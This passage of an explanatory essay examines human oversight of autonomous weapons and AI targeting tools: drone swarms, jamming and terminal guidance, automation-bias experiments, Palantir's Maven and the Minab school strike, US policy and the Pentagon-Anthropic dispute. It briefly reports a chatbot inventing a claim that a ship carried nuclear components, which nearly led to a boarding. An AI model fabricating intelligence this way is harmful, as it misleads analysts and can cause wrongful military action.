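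One experiment seems to contradict such low limits. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies commanders who each ran a swarm of ground and air robots in exercises held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at US Army urban training sites. In the last exercise, the swarm had more than 100 vehicles. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the commanders completed their missions, although their estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time. But a commander can complete a mission without checking what each robot is about to do. If all 100 robots were armed and each shot needed its own judgment, many shots could go unexamined during a few minutes of overload.

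The number of machines can also change during a mission as some crash and others join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people short clips of simulated swarms in which one drone vanished, and asked what colour it had been. Changes of two or four drones from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy, but people did worse after the swarm grew by eight or more. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set a universal limit on how many machines one person can manage, because it varies with the task and the interface.

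### When the link fails

A supervisor who has enough time to intervene still needs a working connection to the drone, and small attack drones often lose that connection in the last seconds of flight. The operator's signal comes from kilometres away, while the enemy's jammer is often close to the target, so the jamming gets stronger relative to the signal as the drone approaches. Hills and buildings can also block the signal when the drone descends.

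If a drone flying at 42 metres per second loses its link 300 metres from the target, it has another seven seconds to fly. During that time, the operator cannot call off the strike or see whether a child has run into the road.

Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack anyway. The operator marks a target on the video, and software tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that this was the only way either side in Ukraine had so far used machine vision on a large scale. A person still chooses the target, but nobody can stop the drone during the last part of the flight.

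Jammers also attack satellite navigation, which needs a separate solution. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, describes long-range drones that navigate using stored pictures of the terrain. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching images of the ground in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, an investigation of Russian autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. A drone that navigates this way doesn't necessarily choose its own target, although news reports often call both abilities "autonomous".

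In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens, according to Just Security. The quadcopters could on their own adjust their flight after losing the pilot's signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. The targets were parked aircraft, which were unlikely to move in the last few seconds, so the operators' choice would still be valid when the drones arrived. With vehicles on a road, it is much less certain that the choice would still be valid.

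### Attack drones that may choose their own targets

The Russian V2U seems to go further, since Ukraine's military intelligence says it can search for and select targets by itself. It carries an Nvidia computer module and can probably navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored images. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the V2U's first known combat use to February 2025. By mid-May, according to the Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov, Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day.

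Beskrestnov reported that seven V2U drones attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, apparently after detecting vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. If the targets were civilian and the drones did choose them, the software may have mistaken them for military targets. Long War Journal adds that the software's makers could also have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles, since soldiers on both sides use them.

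This evidence is a better guide to what the V2U may be able to do than to what happened in a given strike. The V2U also has a manual mode in which a pilot flies it over the mobile phone network. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* warns that there is "likely a lot of nuance" in the claim that the V2U selects its own targets. Meduza reports that large-scale use was still limited to terminal guidance in August 2026, which would be hard to explain if dozens of V2Us a day had been selecting their own targets in 2025. Perhaps many of them had pilots or flew to targets that people had set in advance.

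The clearest case so far is an attack on July 6, 2026, when Russian Molniya drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza reports that the drone that killed them was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also say they found code showing what kinds of targets the drones had been trained to recognise.

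A drone without an antenna can't receive a radio command to stop after launch, so there is much less doubt about whether a person could have intervened than there was with the Kargu-2 in Libya. It is less clear who chose the target. The investigators think an operator programs the drone to fly to a chosen place, such as a petrol station, and the drone then chooses what to hit there, such as the propane tanks. This account relies on Ukrainian officials and experts, although New York Times reporters did see the modules inside two other drones.

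Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026, with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but that doesn't establish that the drones over Kyiv did so.

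### Does speed force people out of the loop?

In another foreword to the book Wright and colleagues edited, the American general James Rainey says he expects robots to fight each other "at machine speed" soon. If one side's machines fire within a second and the other side's wait ten seconds for approval, the side that waits loses its machines first. That side then has a strong reason to drop the approval step, which puts the same pressure on its opponent. Rainey wants to leave people free to decide when to use lethal force, but that will be difficult if both sides' machines fight that fast.

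The argument is sound where the enemy determines how much time there is to decide, but that time partly depends on choices by both sides, such as building a faster missile or removing an approval step. One army can't reverse this alone, because slowing its own weapons doesn't slow the enemy's, but it can lengthen its own veto window. If the soldiers facing the drone in the table put a sensor one kilometre further forward, they would detect it at 1,300 metres and have about 27 seconds to decide instead of three. They could also assign more operators.

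The case for speed is much stronger for defence against incoming munitions than for attack. An object flying at a ship at twice the speed of sound is very likely to be a weapon, there is probably nobody on board, and the crew may die if they hesitate. An attacker usually chooses when to start and can often circle, wait or turn back, so hesitating usually means only that the target escapes. Targets on the ground may also have civilians nearby, so the person needs more time to understand what is there.

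Some attacks are as urgent as defence. A rocket launcher may be about to fire at a town and drive away, so an attacker who spends a minute checking the surroundings may be too late. But a person can still choose that launcher as the target and let terminal guidance steer the weapon into it. Jamming is also a reason to let the machine fly the last few seconds, but not to let it choose the target. If the enemy jams the link earlier in the flight, armies can use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, as both Russia and Ukraine do.

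Fan-out, the number of drones one person can operate, is the better explanation for why the drones in Zaporizhzhia would need to choose what to hit. A drone that needs no attention after launch doesn't limit how many others the same person can send, so an army can send more drones if it gives up the veto, even when there is plenty of time to use it. Speed and jamming don't explain that need, because a petrol station doesn't move and an operator could have marked its tanks on a photograph before launch.

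## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

A supervisor with enough time and a working link can stop a bad strike, but only after noticing that something is wrong. When people fail to notice, the usual explanations are automation bias, loss of vigilance and loss of situation awareness.

### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead someone to act on wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a rocket launcher. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A soldier can make either error when a headset draws a box around the wrong figure or fails to mark the right one.

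Relying on a machine is a bias only when it goes beyond what the machine's accuracy justifies. If software identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time and an analyst does so 80% of the time, an analyst who overrules the software on a hunch will usually be wrong. The opposite of over-reliance is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

People who watch for rare events lose vigilance and get worse at spotting them, and a machine's errors become rarer as it improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An army that improves its software therefore can't assume that its staff will keep catching the same share of the remaining errors.

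People lose situation awareness when they stop following events closely enough to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, which then failed. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because people who watch a program make decisions understand the situation less well than people who make the decisions themselves. Someone supervising a weapon has limited time to veto its action, and slower decisions use up more of that time.

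### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject to use a military task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, then did five practice rounds with feedback. In each of the ten rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

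After participants gave an answer, they usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then change their answer.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, how often they did so depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated probability of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a tool but not enough to recognise its limits.

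But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The top of the scale also depends on fairly few people, because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure errors, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%.

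Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets made the mistake 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%. Adjusting for practice scores helps account for this gap, but it can't remove every difference between the groups.

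Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they conclude that aversion was more common than bias. The 45% figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include cadets whose first answer already matched the AI's correct advice, so they had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in about 44% of them. That makes about 520 trials with advice, almost the same as the 516 in the analysis.

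The experiment provides little evidence about vigilance or situation awareness, because participants spent about 12 minutes on a survey and made each identification themselves before receiving the AI's input. It also could not measure errors of omission. Even so, Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which shows how little it has been measured among the people who do this work.

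There is even less evidence on military staff who use language models. A language model's answer is harder to check than an aircraft silhouette, because the user often can't compare it with a picture and has to trace it back to its sources. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship. We can't tell from one incident how often analysts catch invented claims, since the ones they catch early rarely make the news.

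### What an approval step does to the error rate

In a hypothetical example, software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Human reviewers reject 30 of the wrong targets and 45 of the right ones.

| | Wrong targets | Right targets | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominated | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Rejected | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| Approved | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |

The reviewers reject 30% of the wrong targets and only 5% of the right ones, which is better than chance. But this lowers the share of approved strikes that are wrong only from 10% to 7.6%. To get that share below 1% while still approving the same 855 right targets, they would have to reject 92 of the 100 wrong ones.

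The total number of wrong strikes also depends on how many targets the software nominates. If better software cut the error rate from 10% to 5% and reviewers still caught 30% of the errors, 35 wrong targets in every 1,000 nominations would get through instead of 70. But if the army used the new software to process 10,000 nominations instead of 1,000, it would strike 350 wrong targets, five times as many as before, even though each strike would be more likely to be right.

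### A thousand targets in a day

The number of targets has grown, largely because of software that supports targeting decisions but doesn't fire weapons. Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, and Ukraine uses several, including Delta. The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the most detailed public account of it.

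In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone footage and put a yellow box around anything that may be a target. A user can select a box and compare the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or other weapon that could strike what's inside, then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Language models, so far Anthropic's Claude, let users ask questions in ordinary words and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

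In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, because people still check the AI's labels. But it gives figures only for speed and staffing, not for how many errors those people catch. Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, says that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, so a smaller staff need not mean less analysis. But even by that estimate, the earlier staff of 2,000 would have done as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts, three times the size of the smaller team of 20.

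There is little public evidence on accuracy. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that AI reduced it. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since other parts of the campaign could have changed too, but it counts against the claim that AI had already made strikes safer for civilians. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems in the Iran war had largely performed as programmed, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

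### Two shootdowns with opposite errors

In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

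On this account, the problem was closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. The case shows that an approval step can add an error as well as remove one. It doesn't show that Aegis would be safer without a crew, because we can't infer the system's error rate from one correct identification. It also doesn't show that the crew distrusted computers in general, since frightened people can misread a display they trust.

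During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

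The Patriot case is better evidence of over-reliance, but the organisation was partly responsible for it. A crew that follows a procedure of trusting the machine may have no personal bias, and warning its members about automation bias wouldn't change the procedure. It is also unclear from the shootdowns how much was due to misplaced trust and how much to lack of time. A sceptical crew might have made the same mistake if it had only seconds to question the system's output.

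### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that helped the Israeli military produce lists of suspected militants. The investigation, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the military relied heavily on these lists and that people checked them only very briefly. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, recounts the claim that staff approved the system's recommendations after about 20 seconds and treated them as equivalent to human analysis.

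The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said its systems aid human analysts and don't replace them, and called the published figures "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept.

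If staff approved Lavender's names in 20 seconds because they trusted the software too much, that was automation bias. If commanders knew that a certain share of the names would be wrong and accepted it, the staff were carrying out a policy, and more careful operators would not have changed it. The public record establishes that Lavender existed and that the army used it to analyse intelligence about suspects, but not how often the system was wrong, how long reviewers took or how many errors they caught.

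### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Torpey reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher figure.

US databases had listed the site for years as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility. But by about 2017, new walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base next to it, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

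People broadly agree that the record was out of date, but disagree about whether AI made people less likely to notice. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed human analysts. The site was a fixed target that had probably been on an American list since long before the war, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. US officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

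In September, Bloomberg published a different account, based on interviews with officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. As Torpey summarises it, staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some people at Central Command relied too much on the software and expected it to flag stale or contradictory records. Target-list work took minutes instead of hours, and the pace of the opening attack left less time for further confirmation.

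Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. This is compatible with much of what the officials said, because software can work as designed while its users believe it performs a check that it wasn't built to perform.

CNN's sources gave another explanation, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". If so, haste explains the failure better than trust in the machine does. If staff instead took the absence of a warning as proof that a record was sound, they made an error of omission. Both accounts may be true of different people or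 programs.

As of late October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. That month, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Even if he is right, AI could still have influenced the decision, because automation bias affects the people who make decisions.

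Minab shows that human approval can miss an error that an internet search would have exposed. It doesn't show that Maven introduced the error, which was years old, or that a slower staff without Maven would have found it. Lawfare argues that AI magnifies old sources of error by letting forces act on bad data faster and on a larger scale. This explanation fits the known facts best, but it depends on how much checking the staff would have done without Maven.

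### Which remedies work?

The evidence for training is the most encouraging. When the AI was wrong, the estimated error rate for West Point cadets was about ten percentage points lower than for comparable civilians, but this comparison between two groups doesn't measure the effect of a course. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that brief training could be risky, since people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none. A one-day introduction to a targeting program might therefore make staff trust it more without teaching them when to doubt it.

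Telling people how reliable an adviser is seems to help those who know how to use that information. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. For the matched civilians, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. In the full nine-country sample, describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers after AI advice by about 1.7 percentage points.

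These results concern a description of the adviser as a whole, but targeting software often gives each target its own score, which can also mislead. The Cove imagines a commander with 90 seconds to decide on a recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94. If that score only measures how well an image matches a category of building, it doesn't account for the image being eight years old.

Adding friction means making approval take some effort, for example by requiring reviewers to write down their own judgment before they see the machine's. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues don't report how much these designs help, so it isn't clear how many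 more errors a targeting staff would catch.

Participants in both aircraft experiments had to answer before they saw any advice, which made it somewhat harder to simply accept that advice. A Maven user may see the yellow box before making a judgment. Error rates among real users could therefore be higher than in the experiments, even if the users have the same training as the cadets. The battlefield experiment by Rovira and colleagues supports this, because wrong software harmed people's decisions much less when it gave them only a list of facts, without a recommendation.

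Nobody seems to have measured how second checks affect targeting, though they are easy to justify in theory. The Cove proposes that units try having a second authority approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk, and having a legal officer use evidence "independent of the AI" to check whether the target is lawful.

How much a second check helps depends on how independent it is. In the illustration, the first reviewers approved 70 wrong targets and 855 right ones. If a second group is independent and equally accurate, it will catch 21 of the wrong targets and reject about 43 of the right ones, lowering the share of approved strikes that are wrong from 7.6% to 5.7%. But if the second group looks at the same outdated image and misses the same errors, it may catch none of the 70 and still reject about 43 right targets, which would raise the share to 7.9%.

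In Minab, an independent check would have needed a source other than the old database record, such as a recent satellite image or the school's website. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm might have looked for such a source, but it had shrunk from ten people to one, and Torpey reports that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the launch. After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures.

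Checks also block some strikes on valid targets. In the illustration, the two independent reviews together prevent 51 wrong strikes and 88 right ones. A commander whose superiors count targets struck per day will immediately notice the 88 lost strikes but may never learn that 51 mistakes were avoided.

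## Where do governments and armed forces draw the line today?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The law of war covers them like any other weapon, but it sets no minimum time for checking a target and doesn't list the steps a machine may take alone. Governments settle these matters in their own policies. The United States has one of the most detailed policies, and in June 2026 its president ordered the Pentagon to update it.

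### Which American weapons need senior approval

The U.S. Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and issued the current public version on January 25, 2023. The directive bans no class of weapon. It allows even a weapon that finds and attacks people with no operator able to stop it, if the weapon is lawful and the right officials approve it.

Senior US defense officials have to approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

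The first review mainly covers design and plans. The officials check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, that the weapon will keep its attacks within the intended time and area, and that the design accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target. By the second review, the military must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures. It must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

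Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only materiel (military equipment) as targets
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, also only against materiel
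- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel

A ship's Phalanx gun fits the second exemption when it fires at incoming missiles. A supervised air defence battery that may fire at crewed jets seems to fit it too, because the military counts aircraft as materiel. A new American drone that searched for enemy radars by itself, as Israel's Harpy does, would need both reviews.

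An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This rule is easy to apply to a new warhead but harder with software that engineers retrain every few weeks, because many small updates can add up to a very different weapon.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment still apply, but the three officials do not have to confirm that the weapon meets them.

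Outsiders can't tell how strict the process is. In 2019, seven years after the process began, the Pentagon said no weapon had yet needed to go through it, according to the news site Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department still discloses little about which weapons it has reviewed.

### The order to update the directive

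On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*. It replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject and directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon must then review every year.

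The deadline passed on September 3. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to American rules.

NSPM-11 calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it doesn't specify which rules should change. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed." A weapon could arguably meet that definition even if its users had no chance to veto a strike, as long as they learned of a bad strike afterwards and corrected the software before the next one.

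Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that he didn't see "a dramatic break" in the memorandum. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive and co-wrote two of the studies discussed above, also found more continuity than change. But the practical effect of the memorandum's safeguards depends heavily on the new directive.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was more worried. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment.

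A Pentagon official replied to such concerns in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article by the news site NOTUS, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." This is wrong if "in the loop" means that a person selects or approves each target, because the directive sets out how to get permission to field weapons that need no such approval. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon.

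Others want the directive to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring programs like Maven under the directive.

Congress may put some of these rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on June 10. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would turn the existing review process into law and create a register of failures and near misses. It would also require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets.

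Taken literally, the supervision rule is stricter than the directive, because a drone that flies without a radio link would have trouble meeting it. The House committee's version leaves more decisions to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate text might not become law. Enforcement could also be weak, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

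### A command for autonomous warfare

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each of the others runs operations in a region, such as the Middle East, or a field, such as cyberspace.

The Pentagon aims to bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to begin operating by October 1. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

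The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less on weapons than the enemy loses. It doesn't mention human judgment. The new command would still have to follow Directive 3000.09. But an organisation that exists to field large numbers of drones will be constrained by any limit on how many one person may supervise, and it will have a four-star commander to argue against that limit.

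### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has also argued with a supplier over who may set limits on the military's use of AI. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered a new policy under which AI companies would have to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang. Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using, offered to adapt its terms but refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons.

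Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current frontier models weren't reliable enough to power them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use Claude, or any other frontier model, in an autonomous weapon. The argument was therefore about what the military might do later, and it didn't affect Claude's role in Maven, where people order the strikes.

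The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should set the limits. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. NSPM-11 adds the practical concern that a company might disable a system that troops depend on during a mission.

In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) connects it to a law that lets the government direct private industry in the name of national defence. Anthropic still refused, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. Liang describes the Pentagon's measures as coercive and unprecedented against a prominent American technology firm.

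Three months later, NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, block its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

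The memorandum doesn't mention usage policies, so how far these terms reach is debatable. A company that runs a model on its own servers can plainly block its use. A company that hands over the model, with only a contract to forbid certain uses, can sue but can't switch the model off. A model that its maker trained to refuse certain requests is harder to classify.

If Amodei was right about reliability, the testing that Directive 3000.09 requires should reveal the problem even without Anthropic's contract. The argument for the contract is that the Pentagon can waive its own senior review or rewrite its own directive, but it needs Anthropic's agreement to change the contract. The objection is that a private company would decide which lawful weapons an elected government may build, and the company could change its mind too.

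### Similar words in other capitals

Most Western governments require some human involvement, but they describe it differently. The Cove collects several of the official wordings.

| Who | What people must provide | Text |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Directive 3000.09, 2023 |
| United Kingdom | "appropriate human oversight" | Joint Service Publication 936, 2024 |
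| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Principles of Responsible Use, 2021, revised 2024 |
| 42 states | "meaningful human control" | Joint statement in Geneva, 2025 |

British policy also uses the campaigners' phrase. *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from the UK Ministry of Defence, refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". The paper opposes weapons that lack such involvement throughout their life cycle. This may be less strict than it sounds, because a life cycle includes design and testing, so people could supply much of the involvement long before a strike.

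Australia did not join the 42 states. The Cove describes Australia's position as permissive in form and aligned with AUKUS, its security pact with Britain and the United States.

China has called for a narrow ban. In 2018 it said it supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In a 2022 working paper it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and described the unacceptable ones as lethal, free of human control for the whole task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations.

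If the ban applies only to weapons with all five features, it would cover almost nothing that armies want. The drones that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no antenna to receive a stop command, but nothing suggests that they learned new behaviour in flight. China could therefore support this ban and still build drones like them.

Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. According to the legal news site Jurist, Russia said in a 2024 working paper that talks on the subject must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

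### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have come closer to agreement on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use them. Russia was not part of either statement.

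The pledge by the three Western powers is broader because it covers the information behind the decision. If a president ordered a launch because software wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human would still have made the decision, so the launch would not violate the letter of the agreement between Biden and Xi. The Western pledge at least requires human involvement in critical earlier steps, such as judging whether the warning is real. Neither statement is a treaty, and other countries have little chance of checking how a nuclear command system works.

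The Senate committee's draft would write part of this into American law by forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

### What states agreed in Geneva

The main attempt at international rules has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. At their review conference in November 2026, the convention's members did not agree to negotiate such a treaty.

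According to Jurist, they gave their expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law is enough and raised procedural objections. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can stop a proposal that most of its 128 members accept.

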